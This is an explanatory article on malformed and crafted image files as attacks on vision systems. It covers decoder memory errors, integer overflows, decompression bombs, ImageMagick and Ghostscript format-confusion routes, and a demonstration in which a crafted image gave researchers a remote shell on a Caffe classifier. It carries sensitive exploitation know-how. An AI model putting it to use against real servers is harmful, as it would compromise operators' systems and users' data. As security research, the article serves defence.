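# Malformed image files as attacks on computer vision systems

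## How an image file becomes a prediction

A malformed image file breaks the rules of its format or contains parts that contradict each other. Some programs reject such a file and others open it normally. Computer vision systems, which classify, describe or search pictures, have to open image files, so a crafted file can crash them, corrupt their memory, or give the model a different picture from the one a person sees in an image viewer. The attack doesn't alter the model, and it doesn't need an adversarial perturbation, the small, calculated change to pixel values that is the subject of most research on fooling vision models.

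The weakness is in the code that runs before the model. A neural network for vision computes on an array of numbers, but a photograph on disk is a string of bytes, usually compressed. A decoder turns the bytes into an array of pixels, other code resizes the image and rescales its pixel values, and then the model runs. This whole process is called the vision pipeline. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) mapped the general structure of machine learning systems and put input parsing in the first stage, feature extraction. They describe that stage as the only channel between the system and the outside world, so every external attack has to exploit something there.

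### What an image file contains

Most image formats have roughly the same layout. A file opens with a signature, a few fixed bytes that identify the format. Every BMP file starts with the letters "BM", and the second to fourth bytes of every PNG file spell "PNG". A header follows, which gives the width, the height and the number of bits per pixel. Some formats also allow a palette, a numbered list of colours, so that each pixel needs to hold only a position in the list. If a file uses one, the header also gives the number of colours. The picture itself comes next, as compressed data. Around these parts the file may carry metadata, such as the date, the camera model, a colour profile, or an orientation tag for a photograph that needs rotating before display.

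Width, height and bits per pixel together determine how much data decompression should produce, but the compressed data is stored in a separate part of the file, so the two can disagree. Anyone can change the width field from 400 to 40,000 and leave the rest of the file alone. The format's rules forbid this mismatch, but it goes undetected unless the decoder checks for it.

### From bytes to a label

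Suppose someone uploads a phone photograph of a dog to a service that labels pictures. The photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, and the JPEG file is about 3 megabytes.

The software first identifies the file's format. OpenCV, a widely used open-source vision library, uses the file's content and ignores the extension, according to Docs.rs' *Function opencv::imgcodecs::imread*. A file named dog.jpg that begins with a PNG signature therefore goes to the PNG decoder. This lets whoever makes the file choose any decoder on the machine, including decoders for formats that the service's developers never meant to support.

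Next the decoder parses the header and reserves memory for the pixels. At three bytes per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, the dog image needs 36 million bytes, twelve times the size of the file. The decoder calculates this figure from a few bytes in the header, before it decodes any of the picture. OpenCV has a setting that caps the number of pixels. Its reading function returns an empty matrix when the format is unsupported or invalid.

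Decompression then fills the reserved memory. A JPEG normally holds one channel of brightness and two of colour difference, so the decoder also converts these to red, green and blue. Even for a well-formed file, the result depends on the software and its settings. OpenCV stores the colours in the order blue, green, red, and a programmer who forgets this gives the model an image with red and blue swapped. For greyscale, OpenCV uses the format library's own conversion if there is one, and the result can differ from that of OpenCV's general conversion function. Torchvision, the image package of the PyTorch framework, has a switch for applying the orientation tag, as Debian's *decode_image.cpp* shows. With the switch off, a photograph that relies on the tag may arrive on its side.

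In the last steps before the model, the pipeline shrinks the picture to the size the model expects and rescales the pixel values. Many classifiers expect 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The model uses these numbers to compute a probability for each label it was trained on. If it classifies the picture of the dog correctly, "dog" has the highest probability.

In symbols, the prediction is

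f(T(D(b)))

Here b is the file's bytes, D the decoder, T the preparation steps and f the model. D(b) is an array of H rows and W columns with three colour values per pixel, each from 0 to 255. T(D(b)) is an array of the shape f requires. The model outputs label probabilities or, if it answers in words, text.

The decoder D reads the image's height H and width W from the file b itself. D must handle any string of bytes that anyone sends, whereas the classifier f receives input of one fixed shape from the preprocessing step T. Since f never receives b, if D produces an array with the right shape but the wrong values, f computes a prediction from it as it would from any other array.

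The notation treats D as a mathematical function, which only takes an input and returns an output. A real decoder may instead return an error, run forever, or crash. It may also write to memory that belongs to T, to f, or to an unrelated part of the program, and the formula does not rule this out.

### Buffers, the heap and ASLR

A buffer is a fixed-size block of memory where a program keeps data while working on it. The 36 million bytes for the dog are a buffer, and so is the much smaller block that holds a palette. Many decoders are written in C or C++, which do not by default check whether a write stays inside its buffer, so the programmer has to add the check.

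The decoder must read an image's header to determine how large a pixel buffer it needs, so the programmer cannot fix the size in advance. The decoder requests the memory from the heap, the pool from which a running program borrows blocks of whatever size it needs. Blocks on the heap lie near one another, so the memory next to the pixels may hold another user's picture or an address that the program will later jump to.

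An attacker who can write past the end of a buffer usually wants to make the program run particular code, and needs to know where that code is in memory. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) makes this hard because the operating system places the program's memory at unpredictable addresses, and a wrong guess typically causes a crash. ASLR protects the program only while those addresses stay secret. *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in the model server vLLM, which replied to an invalid image with an error message that contained a heap address. The leak cut the number of guesses from 4 billion to about 8.

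The label on that entry is a CVE number, made up of a year and a serial number. It identifies a flaw in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of known software flaws. Researchers, software makers and automatic scanners use the number to refer to the same flaw. A CVE number does not prove that the flaw is serious or that anyone has used it in an attack.

### Who supplies the decoder

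Hardly any developers of vision systems write their own image decoder. A typical Python program calls a single function from OpenCV, torchvision, or Pillow, the usual Python library for images. These libraries pass much of the work to format libraries, each of which handles one kind of file. OpenCV's build options reference and Pillow's *Building from source* document which format libraries each one uses.

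| Format | OpenCV 5, by default | Pillow |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | libjpeg-turbo | libjpeg or libjpeg-turbo |
| PNG | libpng | own code, with zlib for decompression |
| TIFF | LibTIFF | own code, with LibTIFF for compressed files |
| WebP | libwebp | libwebp |
| JPEG 2000 | OpenJPEG | OpenJPEG |
| AVIF | libavif | libavif |
| BMP, GIF | own code | own code |

For several formats, the two libraries run the same code, even though they look like alternatives to a developer. A flaw in libwebp can therefore reach users of both. The stack can also have more layers than the table shows. According to Pillow, libavif is only a wrapper, and another library, such as dav1d or libaom, decodes the AVIF file.

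It is also hard to tell from a version number which decoder a machine runs, because two servers with the same release of OpenCV can decode the same file with different code. OpenCV ships with the source code of most of these libraries. It builds its own copy of a library if the machine lacks one or if the person building OpenCV chooses that option, and otherwise uses the machine's copy. GDAL, an optional library that is off by default, takes priority over the other decoders when enabled.

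PyTorch offers a third route. PyTorch's *[DEPRECATED] Decoding and Encoding images* describes torchvision's main function, which detects the format, calls the matching decoder and returns a tensor, the kind of array on which PyTorch computes. Developers have to call a separate function for AVIF and HEIC files, so the sender has slightly less choice over which decoder runs. JPEG files can also be decoded on a graphics processor. PyTorch has deprecated all of these functions since torchvision 0.29 in favour of TorchCodec, a newer package, so many projects will have to replace their decoding code.

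### Why developers seldom see it

*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a deep learning application as three layers of software. Developers usually work with the top layer, which holds the application's own logic, the model and the trained data. The middle layer is the framework, and the bottom layer contains the building blocks that the framework uses, including image libraries. The two lower layers are often invisible to developers.

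Xiao and colleagues measured three frameworks of the time to show how much code this involves. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines of code and 97 dependency packages, Caffe had 127,000 lines and 137 packages, and Torch had 590,000 lines and 48 packages. The Torch figures are for a version combined with OpenCV, because plain Torch could read few image formats.

The package counts cannot be used to rank the frameworks, because Xiao and colleagues counted different things for each. For Caffe they counted the compiled libraries that the program links to, for TensorFlow the Python modules that it imports, and for Torch the Lua modules. Python modules can rely on compiled libraries of their own, which a count of imports misses. The figures are also dated, since Caffe and the Lua version of Torch have largely gone out of use.

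A more current example is vLLM, which runs large language models on a server, including many that accept pictures. vLLM (2026) lists 69 direct dependencies for version 0.21.0, released in May of that year. Three of them can decode images: Pillow, OpenCV and torchvision. A single server therefore contains at least three candidates for D, and which one runs depends on the code path a request takes. The list includes none of the format libraries in the table above. It also sets no minimum version for Pillow, so an old copy already on the machine will satisfy the requirement.

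Those format libraries arrive inside the packages. A Python package usually comes as a "wheel", an archive that the installer unzips without compiling anything, so the package's makers must compile any C code beforehand and include the result. In *PEP 770*, a proposal for a Python packaging standard, Larson (2025) counted 16 such libraries in the Pillow wheel. Syft and Grype, two common tools for listing software components and finding known flaws in them, detected none of these libraries.

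In 2023, the security company Endor Labs named components of this kind "phantom dependencies". In *Unmasking Phantom Dependencies with Software Bill-of-Materials as Ecosystem-Neutral Metadata*, Larson (2025) searched the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages for them and found 212 to which the most common bundling tool for Linux had added system libraries. This is a lower bound, since other tools leave traces that are harder to search for. Larson's example of the harm is CVE-2023-4863, a flaw in libwebp that attackers were already using and that was exploitable through Pillow. Teams that relied on their scanners got no warning that they needed a newer version of Pillow.

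The gap has begun to close since the Python community accepted Larson's proposal in April 2025, and a package can now carry a machine-readable list of the libraries inside it. Larson reports in *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?* that more than 300 projects were shipping such a list within months. That is a small share of the Python ecosystem, and the list helps only teams whose scanners read it.

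### Which systems open files from strangers

An attacker can exploit a flaw in the decoder D only by getting bytes to it. On this point, Xiao and colleagues mainly distinguish applications that read files or network data from those that take input from a directly connected camera.

The clearest examples of the first kind are services that accept uploads, such as photo storage, search by image, and any website that runs a classifier on what its users send. Content moderation is more exposed than most because it has to open files from people who may mean harm, often before any human has looked at them. These services also process many people's pictures in one program. Stevens and colleagues note that memory corruption could let an attacker alter the data derived from everyone's inputs, whereas an ordinary adversarial input affects only the data derived from the attacker's own.

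Servers for multimodal models, which take pictures along with text, accept files as attachments and sometimes as web addresses. vLLM's *Multimodal Inputs* advises operators to restrict the domains from which the server may fetch media. The stated purpose is to prevent outsiders from making the server request addresses it should not touch, but the restriction also limits who can supply image files. It can still admit files from the public, since the documentation's example list of permitted domains includes upload.wikimedia.org, which hosts publicly uploaded pictures.

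Malformed files can also attack a system during training. A team that scrapes pictures from the web runs the decoder D over millions of files from unknown sources, on machines that also hold the team's models and data. Nobody looks at most of those files before or after they are decoded.

Some vision systems are closed, such as an inspection camera mounted above a conveyor belt and wired to the computer beside it. An attacker can place an odd object in front of the lens, but cannot write a false width into a file header that way. Xiao and colleagues consider the risk from malformed input much lower in such a system, though not zero, because an attacker might compromise the sensor. Many other cameras send their images to a remote server, and an attacker who works out the protocol can send the server their own file directly.

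## What it means for an image file to be valid, malformed or both

Security writers sometimes describe the same image file as both valid and malformed. Stevens and colleagues, for instance, report "valid" JPEG files that crash OpenCV, though many engineers would call any file that crashes a decoder malformed. This is mostly a problem of vocabulary, because "valid" can refer to at least four properties, and a file can have some without the others.

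### Four properties

A file conforms to its format if its bytes obey every rule in the format's specification. Conformance depends only on the file and the specification, so two careful readers should in principle agree on whether a file conforms.

A decoder accepts a file if it returns an array of pixels and reports no error. Decoders differ, so a file that Pillow accepts may fail in OpenCV.

A file looks normal if a person who opens it in an image viewer sees an ordinary picture. The viewer's decoder may differ from the one in the vision pipeline.

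A file is safe for a given pipeline if the pipeline can process it without crashing, running out of memory or exposing other data, and if the model gets the picture that a person would see.

Suppose the download of the dog photograph breaks off just before the end. The file is now malformed, because a JPEG has to end with a fixed marker and this one doesn't. Many viewers will still show the dog, perhaps with a grey strip along the bottom, while stricter decoders will reject the file. It is probably harmless. Someone who calls this file "valid but malformed" means that it opens but breaks a rule of the format.

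An image file can have all three of the other properties and still be unsafe, so it is dangerous to infer safety from any of them. An example is a flaw in ImageMagick, a widely used program for converting and resizing pictures. The PNG format lets a file carry text notes, each made up of a keyword and a string. According to Security Affairs' *Experts warn of two flaws in popular open-source software ImageMagick*, the program treated the string after one particular keyword as the name of a file on the server. It then loaded that file and could embed its contents in the resized picture, so an attacker who got the result back could read the server's data. The attacker could add such a note to any existing PNG. The altered file still conformed to the format, ImageMagick accepted it, and a person saw the original picture.

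ImageMagick's developers have since fixed this flaw (CVE-2022-44268), and the same file is harmless in a current version. Whether a file is safe therefore depends on the version and configuration of the software that opens it, so nobody can tell by examining the file alone.

### The render check

Stevens and colleagues tried to protect OpenCV's image decoder by using another decoder as a filter. The filter loads each picture with PIL, the Python imaging library now maintained as Pillow, and rejects any file that causes an error. They therefore treated acceptance by PIL as evidence that a file was safe to open in OpenCV.

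Of 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, PIL accepted 7 and the photo site Flickr's own rendering software accepted 6. The paper gives PIL's false negative rate, the share of harmful files that get past the filter, as 0.0022%. The correct rate is a hundred times higher, at 0.22%, or about one file in 457. Presumably someone divided 7 by 3,197 to get 0.0022 and added a percent sign without multiplying by 100.

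Even the corrected rate is weak evidence of how well the filter would stop a deliberate attack. It was measured on files that the researchers' tools happened to produce, mostly by altering images automatically. An attacker who knows about the filter can run PIL on the same files beforehand, discard the 3,190 that fail, and send one of the seven that pass. The rate also doesn't account for harmless photographs that PIL would reject, and the paper doesn't report how many there would be.

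The paper's claim elsewhere that most images that crash OpenCV are "valid from a rendering perspective" is a harder problem. If this meant that PIL could render them, the filter would have let through more than half of them.

The researchers may have viewed the images in a program more forgiving than Pillow, which by default refuses a picture whose data ends early. Web browsers, for example, tend to show whatever they have managed to decode. In that case, "valid" would mean that the files look normal, and the two statements would concern different properties. But the paper names no such program, and it would have to be much more forgiving than both Pillow and Flickr's software. Flickr's software also rejected nearly everything, even though its purpose is to show people's uploads.

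Or "most" may refer to ways of crashing OpenCV rather than to files. Automatic testing tends to produce many variants that trigger the same bug, so a handful of renderable images could in theory cover most of those ways. The paper reports "various conditions" under which a valid JPEG stops the program, but not how many there were or which of them the seven files triggered.

The sentence may also be wrong. The count is better evidence, because the paper includes the code that produced it but states no test for "valid from a rendering perspective". The count shows that one decoder accepted at least seven files that crashed another, so a file that one decoder accepts isn't necessarily safe, whatever the truth about the other 3,190.

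The researchers used steered fuzzing, a form of automated testing, to find a separate JPEG that makes OpenCV miss a face. They say it passes the PIL check because it is correctly formatted, which again conflates two of the properties. Passing the check shows only that PIL accepted the file, and decoders accept many files that break a rule. The paper reports no test against the JPEG standard itself.

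### A picture that is too large

A decompression bomb is a small file that expands into an enormous picture, and it can conform fully to its format's specification. The PNG format allows a width and height of up to about 2.1 billion pixels each, and its compression can shrink long runs of identical data by a factor of about 1,000. A single-colour picture of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels takes 7.5 billion bytes of memory at three bytes per pixel, but its file might be only 7 or 8 megabytes.

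Unlike a photograph with an altered width field, the bomb has an accurate header, and a strict validator would find nothing to object to.

The size of a decompression bomb does not prove bad intent, because a mapping agency might have a real aerial picture with the same dimensions. Whether the file does damage depends on how much memory the server has and whether anyone has set a limit. A decompression bomb is not a malformed file, but it belongs in the same discussion because it exhausts memory as some malformed files do, and a cap on the number of pixels works against both.

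### When the name and the content disagree

Giving a JPEG a PNG extension, as in dog.png, is a common accident. It usually causes no problems because many programs ignore the name. The bytes may still fully conform to the JPEG standard, since the filename is not part of them.

An attacker can use a mismatch between a file's name and its actual format to get past a filter on names. A website may accept only names that end in .jpg or .png, then pass the file to software that ignores the name. The upload form's developer believes that two decoders are exposed, when dozens may be.

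Relying on the filename instead doesn't solve the problem. Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications, passed uploads to ImageMagick and the video tool FFmpeg under temporary names that kept the sender's file extension. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Rails Flaw Lets Attackers Write Server Files via Crafted ImageMagick Uploads* (2026), these tools can fall back on the extension when the content doesn't reveal the format. An attacker who chose the filename and declared the content type could then choose the decoder. Rails fixed the flaw in November 2026 and rated its severity 8.8 out of 10.

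In *How We Hacked the Pipes*, Yibelo (2026) tested how common image libraries handle a mismatch between a file's name and its contents. The test files contained EPS, a single-picture form of PostScript, which is a programming language for describing printed pages. Ghostscript, the usual open-source program for running PostScript, was installed on the Ubuntu 24.04 test system. One set of tests traced 145 harmless calls across 29 programming interfaces for images. The researchers also gave the PostScript sample a name ending in .png.

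| Library | Result with EPS content |
|---|---|
| Pillow | started Ghostscript under either name, once the program needed pixels |
| imageio, scikit-image | reached Ghostscript through Pillow |
| Imagick (PHP) | ImageMagick recognised the content and started Ghostscript |
| libvips, in one system build | passed the file to ImageMagick, which started Ghostscript |
| Matplotlib | started Ghostscript for a name ending in .eps, rejected the same bytes named .png |
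| OpenCV, PHP GD, Jimp, Java ImageIO, Go's standard decoders | did not start Ghostscript |

Several of these are everyday tools in computer vision. A developer who replaces OpenCV with scikit-image to read a folder of images probably wouldn't expect the change to add an interpreter for a printing language. Yibelo's audit of source code also found image-decoding calls in InvokeAI, AUTOMATIC1111 and ComfyUI, three programs for generating images with AI. The audit identifies places to investigate but doesn't show that an attack on those programs works.

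The results are a problem for the render check. In Pillow, opening an EPS file only identified it, while loading the pixels started Ghostscript. Stevens and colleagues' filter does both, so on a machine with Ghostscript, a present-day copy of the filter would run a disguised PostScript program while checking whether the file was acceptable. Even if the filter rejected the file, the PostScript program might already have run. In one of Yibelo's tests, a Ruby program using libvips started Ghostscript and then returned an error.

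### ImageTragick2: files that follow the rules and give orders

In formats such as JPEG and PNG, a conforming file represents a grid of pixels. SVG, the usual format for logos and diagrams on the web, instead describes shapes in text and can refer to other resources. A PostScript file is a program that draws the picture when it runs. A file in either of these two formats can conform to its specification and still make the software that opens it do something harmful.

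On 12 November 2026, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University warned of this problem in ImageMagick and nicknamed it ImageTragick2. JVN, a Japanese vulnerability database, gives the warning's number as VU#580079 in its entry *ImageMagickを利用したアプリケーションにおける任意ファイル読み書きの脆弱性* (2026).

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *画像処理のImageMagickを使うサービスに欠陥 細工画像でサーバーのファイル読み書き* (2026) describes two attacks on ImageMagick. One uses an SVG file with a reference that selects ImageMagick's scripting language, MSL. ImageMagick runs the script, which can write the attacker's data to a location the attacker chooses. The other uses a file whose contents look like PostScript, whatever its name. ImageMagick passes it to Ghostscript in a restricted mode, but in the configuration that CERT/CC checked, this mode still allowed reading and writing in the server's directory for temporary files, where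 some web applications keep uploads and login sessions.

Rails had published its own advisory eight days earlier, with a severity of 9.8. The Hacker News reports that the Rails upload component analysed each file as soon as a user attached it, so an attacker didn't have to wait for the application to make a thumbnail. The component didn't limit which ImageMagick handlers an upload could reach. That left only the server's own ImageMagick policy to block the attack, and the policies that Debian and Ubuntu ship didn't block it.

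Some AI systems are exposed too. CERT/CC notes that generative AI services use ImageMagick to prepare input images and convert their output, and it advises operators of these services to apply the same controls.

This attack does not require a malformed file. According to OpenNET's *Атаки на приложения, использующие ImageMagick в конфигурации по умолчанию* (2026), a Russian report on the warning, the cause is permissive default settings, not an error in ImageMagick's code. The project's developers similarly regard behaviour that an administrator could restrict as a configuration issue, and they describe the default policy as deliberately open and intended for isolated environments. They also supply stricter policies. The one with the tightest limits on formats, meant for public websites, allows only GIF, JPEG and PNG. According to ImageMagick's *security policy*, it also prohibits indirect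 reads.

ImageTragick2 is not a malformed-image attack, because the SVG or PostScript can be well formed. A filter that looks for broken files can therefore pass these files. The dispute over whether the program has a flaw is about who should fix the problem. A program that lets a stranger's picture write files on a server arguably has a flaw, whatever its developers call it. CERT/CC seems to lean towards this view, since it published the matter as a vulnerability and registered the default settings as a separate item.

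The original ImageTragick, from May 2016, was closer to an ordinary bug. ImageMagick can hand some formats to outside programs through a feature it calls a delegate. CERT/CC's *ImageMagick does not properly validate input before processing images using a delegate* (2016) traced the flaw to a filename that ImageMagick did not filter well enough before putting it into a command. Updated versions fixed that. In 2026, CERT/CC warned that updating alone may not help if the policy still permits the dangerous formats.

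Such a file can contain almost no image. Antipov (2026) reported in July, in *От загрузки SVG до root за секунды*, that a single-pixel SVG had been enough to take full control of Microsoft servers.

### Upload2Shell: a disguised document and a real bug

Five days after the CERT/CC warning, Yibelo published an attack, Upload2Shell, which begins much like the PostScript route. In a test modelled on WordPress, the uploaded file contained PostScript but had a name ending in .pdf, and ImageMagick passed it to Ghostscript to make a preview. The researchers could get almost every application with file uploads that they tried to pass a file with a trusted extension to Ghostscript.

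After that, ImageTragick2 uses what the restricted mode permits, while Upload2Shell escapes the mode through CVE-2026-125396, a flaw in the Ghostscript code that loads Type 1 fonts (an old PostScript font format). That code kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, so a crafted document could overwrite the data that enforced the restrictions and then run commands on the server.

This makes Upload2Shell the hardest case to classify. It resembles a malformed-image attack in its effect on software, since a program that turns a file into pixels corrupts its own memory, but the file itself may not be malformed. PostScript is a programming language, and a program can trigger a bug in its interpreter through a series of steps that are each allowed, without one broken field. Upload2Shell is best treated as closely related to malformed-image attacks. Patching Ghostscript fixes the memory error,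 as patching a decoder would fix one there, but a pipeline that never runs Ghostscript avoids the problem entirely.

### A working definition

An image file is malformed if it breaks its format's rules or contradicts itself. A malformed-image attack deliberately uses such a file to make a decoder crash, hang, exhaust or corrupt memory, read data it should not, or produce a different picture from the one a person sees.

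The contradiction has to be inside the file. A misleading extension doesn't count by itself, although it often helps a malformed file reach the decoder it can break. An attack that uses only the filename, like the one eSecurity Planet's *Pillow Flaw Could Turn Image Filenames Into Code Execution* (2026) describes, also falls outside the definition. The interrupted download of the dog image is malformed by accident, so it isn't an attack.

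"Crafted file" is a broader term that covers any image file built to do harm. It includes decompression bombs, the SVG and PostScript files of ImageTragick2 and Upload2Shell, and files whose transparency layer shows a person one picture and a model another, even when these files follow every rule of their format. Security advisories often state only that "a crafted image" triggers a flaw, without specifying whether the image breaks any rule, so "crafted" is the accurate word in those cases.

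## How a file makes a decoder fail: memory errors, endless loops and exhausted memory

Most decoder failures happen because the decoder reads a number from the file, such as a width, a count of colours or the length of a block of data, and uses it without checking it against the other numbers in the file or the amount of data present. In an ordinary photograph the numbers agree, so the missing check causes no problems and can go unnoticed in a popular library for years.

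The damage from a bad number in an image file depends on what the number controls. A wrong length can make the decoder copy data past the end of a buffer. A wrong position can send it back to the same place in the file again and again. A huge width and height can use up the machine's memory.

### A palette that is too long

A BMP file with 8 bits per pixel uses a palette that never needs more than 256 colours, because eight bits can represent only 256 values. OpenCV's BMP reader reserved 1,024 bytes for the palette, four for each colour. But Xiao and colleagues found in 2017 that OpenCV copied as many colours as the file's header specified, whether or not they fitted.

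If the header gives 1,000 colours, OpenCV multiplies that by four and copies 4,000 bytes from the file into the palette. The palette has room for only 1,024 bytes, so the remaining 2,976 overwrite whatever the program keeps in the next part of memory. This is a heap buffer overflow, a write past the end of a block on the heap.

The extra bytes come from the file, so the sender controls the length and contents of the overflow. Random bytes will probably crash the program, though perhaps not until it uses the damaged data. Carefully chosen bytes can replace an address that the program will write to or jump to. Xiao and colleagues report that this flaw let them write to memory locations of their choice. Comparing the colour count with 256 before the copy would have prevented the overflow.

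### A product that does not fit in 32 bits

Many decoders store the product of width, height and bytes per pixel in 32 bits, which can hold numbers only up to 4,294,967,295. A larger product causes an integer overflow, in which the computer keeps only the remainder after division by 2³².

Take a picture 65,536 pixels wide and 21,846 high, with three bytes per pixel:

65,536 × 21,846 × 3 = 4,295,098,368

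4,295,098,368 − 4,294,967,296 = 131,072

The decoder reserves 131,072 bytes for a picture of over 4 GB. A single row takes 196,608 bytes, so the decoder writes past the end of the buffer before finishing the first row.

A current example is a bug in libheif, a library for HEIF, the default format for iPhone photographs. HEIF files can contain masks, which mark regions of a picture with one bit per pixel. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47714*, libheif multiplied the mask's width by its height in 32 bits, then divided by eight to get the buffer size in bytes. The product could wrap round before the division, which left the buffer far too small for the mask. Version 1.22.0 fixed this.

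Even a well-formed file can cause an integer overflow. TensorFlow's GIF decoder multiplied the number of frames by the height, width and number of colour channels. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3321* gives the example of a Full HD screen recording with at least 346 frames, which would last less than 12 seconds at 30 frames per second. At 346 frames, the recording needs 2,152,396,800 bytes, slightly more than a signed 32-bit number can hold. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, such files crashed TensorFlow until a fix in 2023.

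Checking the size first doesn't help if the check contains the same error. Averlon's *CVE-2026-5443* describes a decoder for DICOM, the standard format for medical images, that validated the length of the pixel data but calculated it with a 32-bit multiplication. With the dimensions above, such a check could calculate a length of 131,072 bytes for a 4 GB picture and accept the file.

OpenCV's developers avoided this problem in a size check that Xiao and colleagues reproduce. The check requires the width and height to be positive and below fixed maximums. It then converts both to 64-bit numbers, multiplies them, and compares the product with a maximum number of pixels. The product of any two 32-bit numbers fits in 64 bits, so it can't wrap round. The developers put the check in the general image-reading code, so it applies to every format, not only BMP.

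The bug behind that patch was an out-of-bounds write in the BMP reader. BMP files usually store the bottom row first, so the reader calculated the address of the last row in the buffer from the image's height and started writing there. With an extreme height, that address could be outside the buffer.

### Two fields for one length

A HEIF file can hold several items, such as a main picture, a thumbnail and a mask. A table gives the position and length of each item's data, while the width and height are stored elsewhere. The table and the dimensions therefore each imply a length for the same data, and the file's maker can set them independently.

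NVD's *CVE-2026-32741* describes how libheif reserved a buffer based on the mask's width and height, then copied in all the data that the table listed for the mask. A mask of 64 by 64 pixels at one byte per pixel needs 4,096 bytes. If the table lists 10,000 bytes of data, the last 5,904 go past the end of the buffer.

The flaw was in a shortcut that libheif used to copy the whole mask at once when the mask's rows needed no padding in memory. The attack worked with libheif's default security limits and without plug-ins. Intruder's *CVE-2026-32741* (2026) dates the public entry to 19 May 2026, and version 1.22.0 has the fix.

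Three months later the same mistake turned up elsewhere in libheif. A HEIF file can store a sequence of frames, each with a separate layer for transparency. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-62291* (2026) explains that libheif didn't check that the transparency layer had the same dimensions as the main frame. When a program saved the frame again, libheif sized the output buffer by the main frame but copied the transparency layer at its own, larger size. The file therefore passed through the decoder without causing harm but corrupted memory in the encoder, so it can affect a service that converts uploads to another format, which runs both.

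Flaws in HEIF libraries have consequences well beyond crashes, as the security company Hacktron demonstrated against live services in Hacktron's *HEIF Heist*.

### Fifteen flaws in 2017

Xiao and colleagues found the OpenCV palette bug during a wider search for flaws in TensorFlow 1.2.1, Caffe 1.0 and Torch7 combined with OpenCV, and in the packages that the frameworks' sample applications used. They mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically altered inputs to find those that make it fail. They report dozens of flaws, 15 of which had received CVE numbers.

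| Package | What it handles | CVEs | Threat listed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | images | 11 | 7 crashes, 2 denial of service, 1 heap overflow, 1 integer overflow |
| OpenEXR | images for film production | 1 | crash |
| libjasper | JPEG 2000 images | 1 | heap overflow |
| NumPy | numerical arrays | 1 | denial of service |
| wave.py | sound files | 1 | denial of service |

The paper describes these as flaws in deep learning frameworks and their dependencies, but all 15 are in the dependencies. The two listed for TensorFlow do not involve images, so the table is evidence about image decoding only for Caffe and Torch. TensorFlow's own code did have image flaws. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2018-21233* describes an integer overflow in the BMP decoder of versions before 1.7.0. The overflow made the program read past the end of a buffer (an out-of-bounds read), which might have disclosed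 other data from its memory.

A flaw labelled "Crash" in the last column may be more serious than the label suggests. The paper lists CVE-2017-12603 as a crash, but one of its authors later named it as the way into a server.

### A remote shell and a flying pig

Xiao and colleagues used the palette overflow to take over a sample image classifier that came with Caffe. A crafted picture made the program open a remote shell, a command line through which the attacker can control the machine over a network. The attack achieved code execution, meaning that the attacker's own instructions ran on the computer that opened the file.

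Slides from a 2018 conference talk by Kang Li, a co-author, give more detail. *Reverse Engineering AI Models* describes a small web service that passed uploaded pictures to the Caffe classifier. The researchers had downloaded Caffe from its public repository in October 2017 and built it with OpenCV 2.4.13.4, then the newest stable version in its series. When they uploaded an ordinary picture of a cat, the service returned "cat" and a probability. The crafted picture made the server connect back to the researchers and give them a shell.

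The server belonged to the researchers, but anyone following the installation instructions at the time would have had the same software. The paper doesn't mention ASLR, so it is unclear how much extra work an attacker would have needed on a machine with that protection fully enabled.

The paper makes a weaker claim about wrong labels, saying that memory corruption can "potentially" produce them in two ways. An attacker could overwrite the classification result in memory after the model has computed it, or divert the program's control flow (the order in which it carries out its instructions) so that it skips the model or runs parts of it in the wrong order. The paper cites the out-of-bounds write in OpenCV's BMP reader for the first method, but doesn't report anyone actually producing a wrong label.

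Li's slides report one. They show one photograph of a bulldog in four versions, each given to the same Caffe program:

| File | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | "French bulldog", probability 0.5111 |
| First crafted version | the program crashed |
| Second crafted version | "flyingpig", probability 0.98 |
| Third crafted version | a shell on the machine |

This program's model assigns each image to one of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. None of those categories is a flying pig, and the code number printed beside "flyingpig" is ImageNet's number for a minivan. Changing the pixels could not have made the model return a label outside that list, so the attack must have altered something other than the picture.

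The slides don't explain whether the attack overwrote the result or diverted the program. The Caffe program prints probabilities to four decimal places, as in 0.5111, but the line with the flying pig has only two, so perhaps the attack code printed the line itself and never ran the model. Someone may also have retyped the output for the slide. By 2018 the researchers had demonstrated what the paper said could "potentially" happen, but only once, on their own machine, and without reporting how reliably it worked.

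### Crashes and slow leaks

A crash is enough for many attackers. Denial of service, which means making a system stop responding, usually takes much less skill than code execution because the attacker doesn't need to control what ends up in memory.

In a typical crash, a program tries to use memory that the operating system has not given it, and the operating system ends the program. CERT/CC's *Libheif uncompressed codec lacks bounds check leading to application crash* (January 2026) describes such a case. Libheif's code for uncompressed images calculated a position in the data from values in the file's metadata, without checking that the position was inside the file. It could then read past the end, treat unrelated memory as more metadata, and crash. CERT/CC found no evidence that an attacker could do more than that.

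The faulty code entered libheif in October 2024, and the developer fixed it in November 2025. For over a year, a single image could stop any program that opened it with an affected version, including programs that make thumbnails automatically.

Some invalid files do harm even though the decoder rejects them. When TensorFlow's PNG decoder met an error, it could return without releasing the memory it had allocated, according to AVID's entry on CVE-2022-23585. That memory stayed reserved until the process ended. If each file left 100 kilobytes behind, 10,000 of them would take up a gigabyte. This would hardly matter for a script that opens a few pictures and exits, but a server that runs for weeks could slowly run out of memory while its log showed only properly rejected files.

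### Loops that never end

An endless loop doesn't crash the program and often produces no error message. The program keeps running, so it passes a simple check that the process exists, but it never gets to the next image.

One of the flaws in Xiao and colleagues' table is an endless loop triggered by sound files instead of images. NumPy's function for padding an array repeats a step until it has added enough padding. If the array was empty, a variable in the loop's stopping condition became negative and the loop could never finish. Crafted sound files made a sample TensorFlow application hang.

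Pillow had a similar bug nine years later. An EPS file can contain a block of binary data, preceded by the number of bytes in the block, so that a program can skip over it. Pillow's *12.3.0 (2026-07-01)* (2026) explains that Pillow accepted a negative byte count. This made Pillow skip backward to an earlier part of the file, read forward to the same block, and skip backward again. The developers had added the code that reads these blocks only in version 12.0.0.

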